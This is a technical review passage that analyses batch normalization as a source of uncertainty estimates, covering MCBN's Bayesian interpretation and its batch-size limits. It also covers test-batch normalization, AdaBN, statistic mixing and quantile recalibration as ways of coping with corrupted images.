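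However, this variation covers only a narrow kind of uncertainty. Unlike the networks in a deep ensemble, all passes share the same weights, so they cannot represent uncertainty about whether a filter should respond to fur or to grass. The batch size largely sets the width of $q$, by the variance formula in the previous section, whereas variational inference would normally learn the width during training.

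In standard variational inference, $\theta$ affects only $q$, and the posterior is fixed. Here the weights $\theta$ also determine what the network predicts for given statistics, so changing them changes the posterior that $q$ is meant to approximate. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the labels more probable, without bringing $q$ any closer to the posterior. In one passage, Teye and colleagues instead call $q$ a distribution over weights, since dividing by a random standard deviation amounts to rescaling a unit's weights. That reading avoids the difficulty, but it limits the approximation to rescaled and shifted versions of one set of weights.

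### The match between the losses

The first terms of the two losses agree, because the usual training loss for classifiers is the negative log-likelihood. Both methods also differentiate through the random draw. Variational inference does this by writing $\omega$ as a function of $\theta$ and an outside source of randomness. In batch normalization, that source is the choice of images, and the gradient calculation already accounts for how the statistics depend on the weights.

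Other Bayesian researchers nevertheless avoid batch normalization. The likelihood in $\mathcal{L}$ is a product with one factor per image, but batch normalization makes each prediction during training depend on the other images in the batch. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) describes the likelihood as harder to interpret for this reason, and its experiments use filter response normalization, which treats each image separately. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) links batch normalization and data augmentation to a "dirty likelihood" and includes an experiment without either. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) repeats the objection and adds that a method that samples many sets of weights has to recompute the normalization statistics for each set.

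These three papers treat the weights as the random parameters. The objection applies only partly to Teye and colleagues' formulation. Because $\omega$ contains the statistics, the prediction for an image depends only on that image, $\theta$ and $\omega$. But in training, the network computes $\omega$ from the same images whose labels appear in the loss.

### Independence of the draws

The variational loss requires a separate draw of $\omega$ for every image, but batch normalization makes one draw per training step and shares it across the batch. Teye and colleagues respond that over many passes through the training set, each image is batched with many different images, so the overall distribution approaches the independent case. Sharing a draw does little harm in itself, because the expected value of a sum is the same whether or not its terms are independent. Shared draws therefore make the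 gradient noisier without biasing it.

During training, each image contributes to its own batch statistics, which limits how large its normalized values can become. The published MCBN algorithm leaves the new image out of these statistics, so later layers can receive values that were impossible in training, which can bias the results. The mismatch is greatest for the unusual images that an uncertainty estimate should flag. The limit on normalized values is looser in convolutional layers, where many positions contribute to each mean.

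Each pass at prediction time uses a fresh random batch, so the passes are independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for Image-based Traffic Prediction across Cities* interprets them as independent samples for approximating the Bayesian prediction. However, the samples come from $q$, so more passes reduce the sampling noise but cannot correct any difference between $q$ and the posterior.

### Weight decay as a prior

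The remaining terms match if the gradient of the KL term equals $N$ times the gradient of the regularizer. One way is to use no regularizer and let $N$ grow, so that the KL term becomes negligible next to the sum over images. But this works for almost any prior, and $q$ does not narrow when the batch size is fixed, although the true posterior should narrow towards a point with unlimited data.

Teye and colleagues also examine weight decay, the common penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ on the size of the weights, which they used in their experiments. To obtain a matching prior they assume that:

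- the layers are fully connected, and all of them use batch normalization;
- the normalization has no learned scale or shift;
- the units in each layer are uncorrelated;
- the training set and the batches are large.

Under these assumptions, and with Gaussian distributions throughout, weight decay corresponds to a flat prior on each batch mean. The prior on each batch standard deviation is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance $1/(2N\lambda)$ for classification. Standard residual networks break several of the assumptions because they have convolutional layers, correlated channels, and learned scales and shifts. The large-batch assumption also conflicts with the purpose of MCBN, which estimates uncertainty from the variation between batches, because that variation is small when batches are large.

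The prior is strange even when the assumptions hold. It puts half of its probability on negative values, which a standard deviation cannot take. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and the weight decay of $\lambda = 0.0002$ that Teye and colleagues used, the prior's variance is 0.05. If $\lambda$ stays fixed, this variance shrinks as the training set grows, although a prior should not depend on the amount of data.

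The derivation also drops a term. Take a unit with weight vector $w$ whose inputs are independent with variance 1, so that its activations have standard deviation $\lVert w\rVert$. If the activations are Gaussian and the batch is large, the KL divergence for its mean and standard deviation is approximately

$$N\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2-2\ln\lVert w\rVert+\text{constant}$$

Weight decay supplies only the first part. Teye and colleagues neglect the rest by assuming a narrow prior, but the logarithm is negligible only if the unit's actual standard deviation lies far out in the prior's tail, which means the prior assigns very low probability to the statistics the network actually produces.

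The missing logarithm also affects training. Batch normalization cancels the length of $w$, so shrinking the weights lowers the penalty without changing the predictions, and with weight decay alone the objective has no minimum. The logarithm would stop the shrinking at $\lVert w\rVert^2=1/(N\lambda)$. Shekhovtsov and Flach (2018), in *Stochastic Normalizations as Bayesian Learning*, similarly object that weight decay regularizes a quantity that does not affect the network's output. They infer that some of Teye and colleagues' approximations are probably "too weak".

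Shekhovtsov and Flach propose another Bayesian reading. They describe batch normalization as an exact normalization followed by a random scale and shift, and fix the length of every weight vector at one. If the noise has a fixed distribution, the KL term is constant and does not affect training, so this version does not need a prior that matches weight decay. In an all-convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they confirmed that the variance of the normalized output is inversely proportional to the batch size in every layer they measured. Their version is also approximate, since it replaces the real batches with independent Gaussian-based noise. They give ordinary training a Bayesian form but do not show that the noise has the right size.

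### Results on CIFAR-10 and regression

The theory therefore supports saying that MCBN resembles Bayesian inference more than saying that it is equivalent, and the case for MCBN depends largely on its experimental results. Teye and colleagues tested image classification with a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 in batches of 32. With running statistics, the network's average log-likelihood on the test images was −0.32. The table gives the MCBN result for increasing numbers of passes.

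| Passes | Log-likelihood (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.36 |
| 2 | −0.32 |
| 4 | −0.30 |
| 8 | −0.29 |
| 16 | −0.29 |
| 32 | −0.28 |
| 64 | −0.28 |
| 128 | −0.28 |

The ordinary network's log-likelihood of −0.32 corresponds to a typical probability of 73% for the true class, and the averaged prediction's −0.28 corresponds to 76%. A single pass with random statistics reaches only 70%, so averaging more than makes up for the harm that random statistics do to individual predictions. Some benefit from averaging is guaranteed, because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms. The improvement over running statistics is more informative because it is not guaranteed.

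The experiment does not test whether the spread identifies mistakes. Averaging tends to lower confidence, which can raise an overconfident network's log-likelihood even if the spread contains no information about particular images. Temperature scaling also lowers confidence and needs only one pass, but Teye and colleagues did not include it. They did not test corrupted images either.

The difference between −0.36 and −0.32 also suggests that noise in the batch statistics changed the average loss on these test images, even though the noise averages to zero. This can happen because the loss is not a linear function of the statistics. It is a reason to doubt the claim by Mukhoti and colleagues that batch normalization does not alter the optimum of other variational methods. Their argument is that the batch statistics average out to those of the whole training set.

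For regression, Teye and colleagues trained small networks on eight datasets and made 500 passes per prediction. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is the best constant variance and 100 is a variance chosen with knowledge of each test answer. They computed the score with both the log-likelihood and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole predicted distribution with the answer and is less sensitive to outliers. MCBN beat the constant variance on seven of the eight by each measure, but seldom by more than 10 points.

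The Yacht dataset, with about 60 test examples, gave contradictory results. MCBN scored −56 on CRPS and +46 on log-likelihood, while MC dropout scored +21 and −42. Teye and colleagues suspect that the small sample or the Gaussian assumption behind CRPS caused the contradiction.

They conclude that MCBN performs about as well as MC dropout, but the scores compare each method with a constant-variance version of its own network. MC dropout had higher unadjusted log-likelihoods on seven of the eight datasets, all except Yacht. Some of that difference may come from the networks' average predictions rather than their uncertainty estimates.

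### The spread and the batch size

The appendix of the same paper contains an early sign of a problem. Teye and colleagues retrained the regression networks with different batch sizes, each time using the same size for training and MCBN. The table gives the CRPS, on the scale from 0 to 100, for three of the larger datasets.

| Dataset | Batch 32 | Batch 128 | Batch 512 | Batch 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
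| Concrete | 5.0 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Kin8nm | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Protein | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

At large batch sizes, the advantage over a constant variance almost disappears, because the spread in the regression variance formula shrinks toward zero and leaves only the constant $1/\tau$. Very small batches can also be harmful. With batches of 8, the score was −34.5 for Concrete, although it was 14.5 for Protein.

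Mukhoti and colleagues' main objection to MCBN in 2020 was that its only source of randomness is the batch statistics, which approach the statistics of the whole training set as batches grow. If the batch is the whole training set, every pass gives the same prediction and the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero, regardless of what the network has learned.

To test this, they used images unlike those each network was trained on. They trained a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. They also trained a residual network and a VGG-16 network on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and tested them on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 2,048 for Fashion-MNIST but only up to 512 for CIFAR-10, because computing power was limited. They passed each image through each network 20 times and computed the mutual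 information, which should be higher for the unfamiliar images.

The mutual information fell as the batches grew, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. For the networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, it was almost zero at batch sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. Accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. The CIFAR-10 network scored 93.7% with batches of 32 and 95.5% with batches of 512. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that with large batches MCBN can no longer distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

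The experiment is strong evidence that the size of the spread has no fixed meaning, but weaker evidence that the spread stops ranking images correctly. For a single unit in the earlier calculation, an activation eight standard deviations from the mean has 11 times the variance of one at two standard deviations, whatever the batch size. When variations are small, mutual information is roughly proportional to the variance of the probabilities, so doubling the batch size should roughly halve every image's mutual information without changing their order. A threshold chosen for batches of 32 would fail at 1,024, but a new threshold might work. Mukhoti and colleagues plotted the mutual information but did not report how well it ranked the two kinds of images.

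A later comparison includes a ranking measure, but not for different batch sizes. In *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100 and used SVHN as the unfamiliar set. The last column of the table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method ranks a random unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a random familiar one; guessing gives 0.5.

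| Method | NLL | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 1.54 | 0.112 | 0.389 | not given |
| MCBN | 1.47 | 0.100 | 0.375 | 0.80 |
| MC dropout | 1.43 | 0.065 | 0.393 | 0.69 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.01 | 0.051 | 0.274 | 0.78 |

MCBN improved calibration only slightly and remained far behind the deep ensemble on the first three measures, but it separated unfamiliar images about as well as the ensemble did. This would be expected if the ranking is useful but the spread is too small to correct the confidence. Without an AUC for the unmodified network, though, we can't tell how much of the 0.80 AUC comes from MCBN. Kim and colleagues also tested their own method on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, but compared it only with the unmodified network and one other Bayesian method, not with MCBN.

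### Choosing the amount of noise

Mukhoti and colleagues suggest, but did not test, treating the batch size as a variational parameter, much as users of MC dropout tune the dropout rate. One would train networks with several batch sizes and keep the one with the highest ELBO.

A rough calculation shows how the choice would depend on the amount of data. Suppose random statistics raise the average loss per image by $c/n$, in line with the variance formula, which makes $Nc/n$ over the training set. The KL term penalizes a narrow $q$. For Gaussian statistics that vary independently, it grows by about $\ln n$ per channel, or $C\ln n$ for $C$ channels. The sum is smallest at

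$$n=\frac{cN}{C}$$

The best batch size is therefore proportional to the size of the training set. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Teye and colleagues, a single random pass lowered the log-likelihood by 0.04 at a batch size of 32, so $c$ is about 1.3. With 50,000 training images and about 1,100 channels, the best batch size would be about 60. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude because it uses the loss on test images in place of the training loss. Still, it suggests that the usual 32 was not unreasonable for that network. With the same network and twenty times as many training images, the best batch size would exceed 1,000.

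Mukhoti and colleagues recognize this limit. More data should reduce epistemic uncertainty towards zero, but MCBN can reproduce this only if the batch size grows with the training set, which they say may be impractical. The remedy also requires training a new network for each candidate batch size, since MCBN should use the same batch size as training. Computing the ELBO also requires a prior, which brings back the difficulties with weight decay.

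A single batch size also cannot set the noise separately for each layer. Shekhovtsov and Flach instead used analytic normalization, which calculates the statistics from the network's weights and the training data as a whole rather than from batches. They added noise through a random scale in each channel and learned its variance during training. In eight of the nine layers, the learned noise had a standard deviation between 0.18 and 0.61, compared with 0.02 to 0.05 in the same architecture with batch normalization and batches of 32. In the last layer, the learned noise was smaller than the noise from batch normalization, at 0.024 compared with 0.071.

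On CIFAR-10, averaging 30 passes with the learned noise gave an NLL of 0.20, compared with 0.38 for a single pass without noise and 0.34 for an ordinary batch-normalized network. The comparison changes the normalization and training method as well as the noise, and it depends on a prior that allows very large variation. Even so, it suggests that batches of 32 produce much less randomness in most layers than a Bayesian fit would give, and larger batches would produce even less.

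## Normalizing with the statistics of the test batch

Prediction-time batch normalization takes its statistics from the test images, so unlike MCBN, which takes them from training images, it can correct for fog or noise that affects every test image. Its uncertainty estimate is the confidence of a single prediction, which is useful only if confidence matches accuracy. Nado and colleagues found that on corrupted images, confidence usually matches accuracy better with test-batch statistics than with running statistics. Their explanation combines several claims, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

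### The batch setting and the procedure

Large image-recognition systems seldom classify one image at a time, because graphics processors handle hundreds together at little extra cost. For a few milliseconds such a system holds a batch of unlabelled test images and has not yet made any predictions. Nado and colleagues call this the prediction-time batch setting. The system receives $t$ images drawn independently from an unknown distribution $q$, and it should minimize the expected loss of the whole batch:

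$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ell(y_i,\hat{y}_i)\right]$$

Each prediction $\hat{y}_i$ may depend on all $t$ images. Because the loss is a sum, researchers can still average it over a test set. But images in the same batch share their statistics, so the average is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent predictions. Nado and colleagues conjecture that, in the worst case, the certainty depends on the number of batches, so 10,000 images in batches of 500 would count as only 20 observations.

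The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a batch of test images and run it through the network up to the first normalization layer.
2. Compute the mean and variance of each channel over the batch, normalize with them, and apply the learned scale and shift.
3. Continue to the next normalization layer and repeat step 2, until the network returns class probabilities for every image.
4. Discard the statistics and start again with the next batch.

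The weights, scales and shifts keep their trained values, and no step needs labels. Schneider and colleagues implement this in PyTorch by switching only the normalization layers to training mode. They also tell users to shuffle the test set, though a live system cannot always shuffle its images. If the images are stored class by class, a batch may contain only dogs, and its statistics will then reflect dogs as well as the corruption.

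Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026), in *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, use a newer term, the "test-batch protocol", for normalizing each image with the statistics of its own test batch. Under their "batch-independent protocol", a system estimates the statistics on new images once and then keeps them fixed. Many newer methods also adjust some weights at prediction time, but on networks with batch normalization most of their gain comes from the new statistics. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) gives 200 images as a common batch size for the corrupted CIFAR datasets.

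### AdaBN

Replacing the statistics is an older idea. *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs* (2020) credits Adaptive Batch Normalization (AdaBN) as the first use of batch normalization for domain adaptation, the transfer of a model to a new kind of data. *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (Li, Wang et al., 2016) proposed that a network's weights store information about the labels, while its normalization statistics store information about the domain, such as the camera or the source of the pictures.

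They first checked whether the statistics identify the domain. They took images of the same classes from two collections, Caltech-256 and Bing image search, and passed them in batches of 64 through a network trained on ImageNet. A linear classifier given one layer's means and variances for a batch could tell almost perfectly which collection the batch came from. Batches from the two collections also formed separate clusters in both shallow and deep layers. The experiment supports only part of the hypothesis, because the statistics may contain information about the labels as well as the domain.

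AdaBN computes the mean and variance of every unit over all available images from the new domain, then classifies those images with the new values. On Office-31, a set of office objects photographed in three settings, average accuracy rose from 75.5% to 76.7%. The gain was much larger for finding clouds in satellite images. A network trained on images from one satellite had an overlap score of 39% on images from another, and AdaBN raised it to 65%.

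Nado and colleagues distinguish their method from AdaBN by noting that it needs only one batch rather than the whole target domain. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Li and colleagues had already found that a network using statistics from a single batch of 64 images outperformed the unadapted network. The larger novelty in 2020 was examining how the new statistics affect confidence.

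### Activations that leave the training range

The explanation starts from the claim that corruption pushes activations outside the range on which the later layers were trained, so training did not prepare those layers to handle them. To test this, Nado and colleagues compared the activations just before the final layer of a 20-layer residual network on training images and on each corrupted version of CIFAR-10. They fitted a Gaussian to each set, $\hat p$ for training and $\hat q$ for test, and averaged $\ln(\hat q/\hat p)$ over the test images. They write this as $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, but an average over test images estimates $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. That direction suits their purpose because it becomes large when test activations fall where training activations are rare.

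For one channel with training mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\frac{\sigma_t^2+\mu_t^2-1}{2}-\ln\sigma_t$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation on the test images. The fog in the earlier example raised every activation by 6, which gives a divergence of 18. Doubling the standard deviation without moving the mean gives 0.81, while halving it gives only 0.32, since the activations then stay inside the familiar range.

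With running statistics, more severe corruptions had larger divergences, and the Brier score got worse as the divergence grew. Schneider and colleagues found a similar relationship on ImageNet-C. They measured the shift in each channel by the squared Wasserstein distance, which for two Gaussians is

$$W^2=(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2+(\sigma_s-\sigma_t)^2$$

with $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ from the training images. After dividing by the training variance and averaging over the layers, they obtained one number per corruption and severity. Within each group of corruptions, the error rate rose almost linearly with this number. They fitted a line to one corruption in each group and used it to predict the error on the others. The predictions were off by 6 percentage points on average for noise, 7 for digital corruptions, and 11 for blur and weather.

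These correlations do not prove that leaving the range causes the mistakes. A heavy blur changes the statistics and also destroys detail that no normalization can restore. Schneider and colleagues found that the distance still correlated with the error rate after they replaced the statistics, which suggests that the corruptions that move the statistics furthest also do damage that replacing them does not repair.

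### Returning them to the range

Normalizing with test-batch statistics guarantees that every channel leaves its normalization layer with a mean of $\beta_c$ and a standard deviation of about $|\gamma_c|$, as in training. Experiments were needed to show that the rest of the activation distribution also returns to what it was in training. For Nado and colleagues' 20-layer network, the divergences before the final layer moved close to zero for most corruptions, and the Brier scores were more consistently low. Li and colleagues had earlier found that AdaBN reduced a symmetric version of the divergence by a factor of three to nine in the two layers they measured.

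This evidence is stronger than a correlation because only the statistics change, while the images and weights stay the same. The argument still has a gap. Burns and Steinhardt (2021) point out in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* that matching the overall distribution of activations does not necessarily match the distribution within each class. Suppose cats have an activation of +1 and dogs −1, and a corruption reverses the sign. The mean and variance over a balanced batch do not change, yet every answer is now wrong. Burns and Steinhardt also criticize both 2020 papers for not explaining why the method works so well on ImageNet-C. They argue that it mainly helps with changes in local image statistics, which noise and similar corruptions cause without rearranging the classes.

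Like prediction-time batch normalization, instance normalization keeps activations in a fixed range, but it computes the mean and variance from each image separately. In Nado and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, it improved calibration considerably but lowered accuracy. One version had a lower ECE than prediction-time batch normalization but notably worse accuracy. A plausible reason for the lower accuracy is that an image's own mean and variance help to identify its content, and instance normalization removes them. A batch mean contains little information about any particular image, so subtracting it removes what the images share and keeps their differences.

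Networks without normalization layers also have this problem. Nado and colleagues trained one using Fixup, a special way of setting the starting weights. It did well on clean images but got worse under corruption, much like the network with running statistics. Schneider and colleagues infer that such networks undergo the same internal shift but have no separate statistics that a user could replace.

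### Where the confidence comes from

Familiar activations do not guarantee suitable confidence. Nado and colleagues note that a normalization method could just as well move corrupted images to regions where the classifier has high confidence, but they claim that their method moves the images to regions of low confidence.

An example shows why this needs separate evidence. Suppose a network separates cats from dogs with one feature $x$, which averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs and has Gaussian noise of variance 1. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the correct difference between the two logits is $2x$, and the total variance of $x$ is 2. A corruption then adds noise of variance 6, which raises the total variance to 8. Normalizing with the test batch divides $x$ by $\sqrt{8/2}=2$.

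| Images and statistics | Logit difference | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $2x$ | 84% | 84% |
| Noisy, running statistics | $2x$ | 91% | 65% |
| Noisy, test-batch statistics | $x$ | 83% | 65% |
| Noisy, ideal confidence | $2x/7$ | 65% | 65% |

With running statistics, the noise makes the network more confident while it makes more mistakes. Test-batch statistics bring confidence back to about its level on clean images, because the feature again has nearly the same distribution as in training. But accuracy has fallen, so the network remains overconfident. If restoring the feature's range were the only effect, we would expect confidence on corrupted images to be about as high as on clean ones.

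Nado and colleagues expected roughly this, but their results were better. They sorted the predictions of a 50-layer network on ImageNet-C into 100 confidence bins. Corruption lowered confidence with either kind of statistics, and confidence was slightly lower with test-batch statistics. Test-batch statistics also gave higher accuracy within each bin, though not so high that the network became underconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore narrowed both because confidence fell and because accuracy rose. This is better evidence than the improved Brier scores they also cite, since a Brier score can improve through accuracy alone.

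They suggest that confidence falls below its clean level because the normalized activations don't perfectly match the training activations. Normalization treats each channel separately and does not restore the correlations between channels. Suppose a logit is the sum of ten features, each with variance 1. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10+90\times0.5}=7.4$. If corruption weakens the correlations to 0.2, the standard deviation drops to 5.3, so the logits are typically 29% smaller and the confidence is lower. This would happen even if every feature had its training mean and variance.

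Nado and colleagues looked for such a difference by computing the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which measure how much the activations vary along their main joint directions. The eigenvalues were closer to the training values with test-batch statistics than with running statistics, but they did not match. This is consistent with the suggestion but does not confirm it. The method does not guarantee that the mismatch lowers confidence, and a corruption that strengthened the correlations would make the logits larger.

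### The batch variance as a temperature

Nado and colleagues also compare the method to temperature scaling. Normalization divides by $\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}$, so a batch with more variable activations gets smaller normalized values and, other things being equal, smaller logits. Unlike a fitted temperature, the batch variance needs no labels and changes with every batch. In the cat and dog example, it acts as a temperature of 2, though the ideal temperature would be 7.

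Their evidence is that prediction-time batch normalization gave better calibration under shift than a network with running statistics and a fitted temperature. But renormalizing does more than change the temperature. It also rescales and shifts each channel by a different amount at every layer, and it raised accuracy on corrupted images, which changing the temperature cannot do. A more direct test would keep the running statistics and fit a separate temperature to labelled images of each corruption. Without that test, the comparison shows that the whole procedure beats temperature scaling, but not how much of its advantage comes from the adaptive temperature.

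### Changing one part at a time

Four further experiments by Nado and colleagues alter single parts of the procedure.

If dividing by a larger number makes an overconfident network better calibrated, then increasing the constant $\epsilon$ should help too. In tests of several values on clean test images, $\epsilon$ could be raised at prediction time to about a hundred times its default (0.001 for CIFAR-10, 0.00001 for ImageNet) before accuracy collapsed. Up to that point, single networks became noticeably better calibrated, but ensembles did not, perhaps because averaging already makes their predictions less confident.

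The gain fits the temperature interpretation, but the collapse does not, since a true temperature cannot reduce accuracy. The formula suggests that a large $\epsilon$ can reduce it by changing the balance between channels and almost removing those with low variance. Raising $\epsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.1 shrinks a channel with variance 1 by a factor of only 1.05, but one with variance 0.01 by a factor of 3.2.

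One variant of the method used the test batch's statistics only in the final normalization layer and kept running statistics everywhere else. On CIFAR-10-C, it did noticeably worse than using running statistics throughout. The final layer could rescale its inputs, but the earlier layers had already processed out-of-range activations and passed on the results. This is evidence against any explanation in which the method merely rescales the logits, and it supports the claim that activations inside the network matter.

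They also removed every normalization layer and put a single one before the final linear layer. Using test-batch statistics in that layer gave most of the calibration gain. At first sight this conflicts with the previous result, where renormalizing at the end did not work.

The conflict may arise because the two networks process a shift differently. In a network with ReLU but no normalization or added constants, multiplying the input by a factor multiplies every later activation by the same factor. A change in contrast would then reach the last layer as a simple rescaling, which one normalization step can undo. Frozen normalization layers subtract fixed means, so the same change is no longer a simple rescaling when it reaches the last layer. Nado and colleagues did not test this explanation. The networks also had different architectures and weights, so this comparison is less controlled than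 the others.

**Statistics from the first batch.** For each corruption and severity, they stored the statistics of the first 500 images and used them for all later batches. Performance dropped only slightly on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. The benefit therefore comes from capturing how the corruption changes activations in general, not from the particular images in each batch. This agrees with the earlier variance formula, which gives the mean of 500 independent activations a typical error of only 0.045 standard deviations.

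Fixing the statistics also makes each image's prediction independent of the rest of its batch, which removes the method's main drawback, but the system then has to detect when the corruption changes. Schneider and colleagues describe a compromise that keeps a moving average of the statistics over the test images seen so far. It performed nearly as well as using statistics from the full test set, even when the images arrived one at a time, and a shorter averaging window would let it follow a slow change in the corruption.

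### Mixing training and test statistics

With only a few test images, the batch statistics are noisy, and replacing good training statistics with them can do more harm than the corruption. Schneider and colleagues therefore mix the two:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N\mu_s+n\hat\mu_t}{N+n},\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{N\sigma_s^2+n\hat\sigma_t^2}{N+n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images, and the hats mark estimates from the batch. The training statistics have weight $N/(N+n)$, and the test statistics have weight $n/(N+n)$. The user chooses $N$, which works like a number of imaginary training images added to the batch. Setting $N=0$ gives prediction-time batch normalization, and a very large $N$ gives back the running statistics.

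With $N=16$ and $n=8$, the test batch has a weight of 8/24, or one third. In the fog example, where the channel's mean rises from 0 to 6 and its standard deviation stays at 1, the mixed mean is 2 and the mixed variance is 1. The foggy image with an activation of 8 then normalizes to 6, compared with 8 under running statistics and 2 under a full correction. Pooling 16 training images with 8 foggy ones would give a variance of 9, because the pooled variance also includes the distance between the two means, and the activation would normalize to 2.

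To study the choice of $N$, Schneider and colleagues bound the expected squared Wasserstein distance between the mixed statistics and the true statistics of the test images. The lower bound is

$$L=\left(\sigma_t-\sqrt{\frac{N\sigma_s^2+(n-1)\sigma_t^2}{N+n}}\right)^2+\frac{N^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}{(N+n)^2}+\frac{n\sigma_t^2}{(N+n)^2}$$

The first term is the error in the standard deviation. The second is the error from using a training mean that no longer applies, and it grows with $N$. The third is the sampling noise in the batch mean, which shrinks as $N$ grows. The upper bound adds a correction because the standard deviation is the square root of a random variance, and the average of a square root is lower than the square root of the average. This bound holds at a chosen confidence level because it assumes that the batch variance is not unusually small. Both bounds go to zero as the test batch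 grows, and approach the full distance between training and test statistics as $N$ grows.

The table gives $L$ for eight test images when both standard deviations are 1 and the mean has moved by a small or a large amount.

| N | Weight of the test batch | Mean moved by 0.25 | Mean moved by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 33% | 0.04 | 16.0 |
| Running statistics only | 0% | 0.06 | 36.0 |

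For the small shift, mixing beats both alternatives, and using the eight images alone is worse than not adapting. For the large shift, the noise in the batch hardly matters and any weight on the training statistics is costly. If we leave out the error in the standard deviation, $L$ is smallest at

$$N=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}$$

which is 16 for the small shift. Schneider and colleagues recommend an $N$ between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images. By this formula, those values suit channels whose means have moved by only 0.09 to 0.35 standard deviations.

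Their experiments confirm that an intermediate $N$ works best. For ResNet-50 with eight images per batch, the mean corruption error was 71.6% at $N=1$, 65.0% at $N=32$ and 72.0% at $N=256$. However, the best $N$ rose from 16 for a single image to 64 for batches of 32, whereas the simplified formula gives the same $N$ for any batch size. The bound treats each channel separately, assumes Gaussian activations and does not account for how errors pass from layer to layer, so it explains the trade-off better than it predicts the best $N$. It also applies only to the error in the statistics, not directly to accuracy or calibration.

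### Matching more than the mean and variance

Even with perfect estimates of the mean and variance, normalization doesn't remove other differences between clean and corrupted activations. For example, if a corruption cubes activations of 1, 2 and 3, they become 1, 8 and 27. Normalizing the original values gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22, but normalizing the cubes gives −1.00, −0.36 and 1.37. Normalization can fully undo a corruption only if the corruption just shifted and rescaled the activations.

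Adaptive Quantile Recalibration (AQR) matches the whole shape of each channel's distribution. Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, first run 10,000 training images through the network and store 101 percentiles for every channel, from the lowest value to the highest. At prediction time they compute the same percentiles $p_j^T$ on the test batch and move each activation to the corresponding place among the training percentiles $p_j^S$:

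$$\mathrm{AQR}(x)=p_j^S+\frac{x-p_j^T}{p_{j+1}^T-p_j^T}\,\bigl(p_{j+1}^S-p_j^S\bigr)\qquad\text{for } p_j^T\le x<p_{j+1}^T$$

If the 60th and 61st percentiles are 3.0 and 3.5 in the test batch and 1.0 and 1.2 in training, an activation of 3.2 is 40% of the way from 3.0 to 3.5, so it becomes 1.08, which is 40% of the way from 1.0 to 1.2. Matching percentiles this way recovers the original values in the example with cubes. Mehrbod and colleagues prove that matching exact percentiles undoes any corruption that preserves the order of the activations in a channel.

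The extreme percentiles are hard to estimate, because the highest value in a small batch is usually below the highest among 10,000 images. AQR therefore averages its training extremes over many batches of 100. On ImageNet-C this raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 30.8% to 33.7% with batches of 128.

AQR's gain over matching means and variances is modest. At medium severity on ImageNet-C, with batches of 128, the same network's accuracy was 41.6% with running statistics, 52.7% with test-batch means and variances, and 53.9% with AQR. Most of the possible gain from correcting channels separately thus seems to come from the mean and variance. On CIFAR-100-C, AQR did slightly worse than the simpler method with batches of 128 (62.4% against 63.5%) and about equally well with batches of 512, which is consistent with percentiles needing more images to estimate. Defocus blur, which removes detail,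 was an exception on ImageNet-C, where the simpler method slightly reduced accuracy on blurred images and AQR reduced it further.

AQR works even in networks without batch normalization, including Vision Transformers. Mehrbod and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unknown whether matching the full shape also improves calibration. AQR corrects each channel separately, so it leaves the covariance mismatch that Nado and colleagues observed.

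Correcting the covariance as well would require inverting a matrix at every layer. Li and colleagues considered this for AdaBN in 2016 but rejected it because it took too much computation and was often impossible. For example, a covariance matrix for 512 units has no inverse if it is estimated from a batch of 64 images. Larger batches would not necessarily help. In Nado and colleagues' 20-layer network, all but about 12 eigenvalues of the covariance matrix before the final layer were close to zero, and dividing by such small numbers would greatly amplify any error in estimating them.

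## Results on corrupted-image benchmarks

In 2020, Nado and colleagues and Schneider and colleagues both found that normalizing with test-batch statistics greatly reduces image classifiers' errors on corrupted images. Newer methods have reached lower error rates by also updating some of the network's parameters, and researchers now use prediction-time batch normalization mainly as a baseline for those methods. It remains more competitive on calibration than on error rate, because updates that raise accuracy can also make a network overconfident.

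### Error rates in 2020

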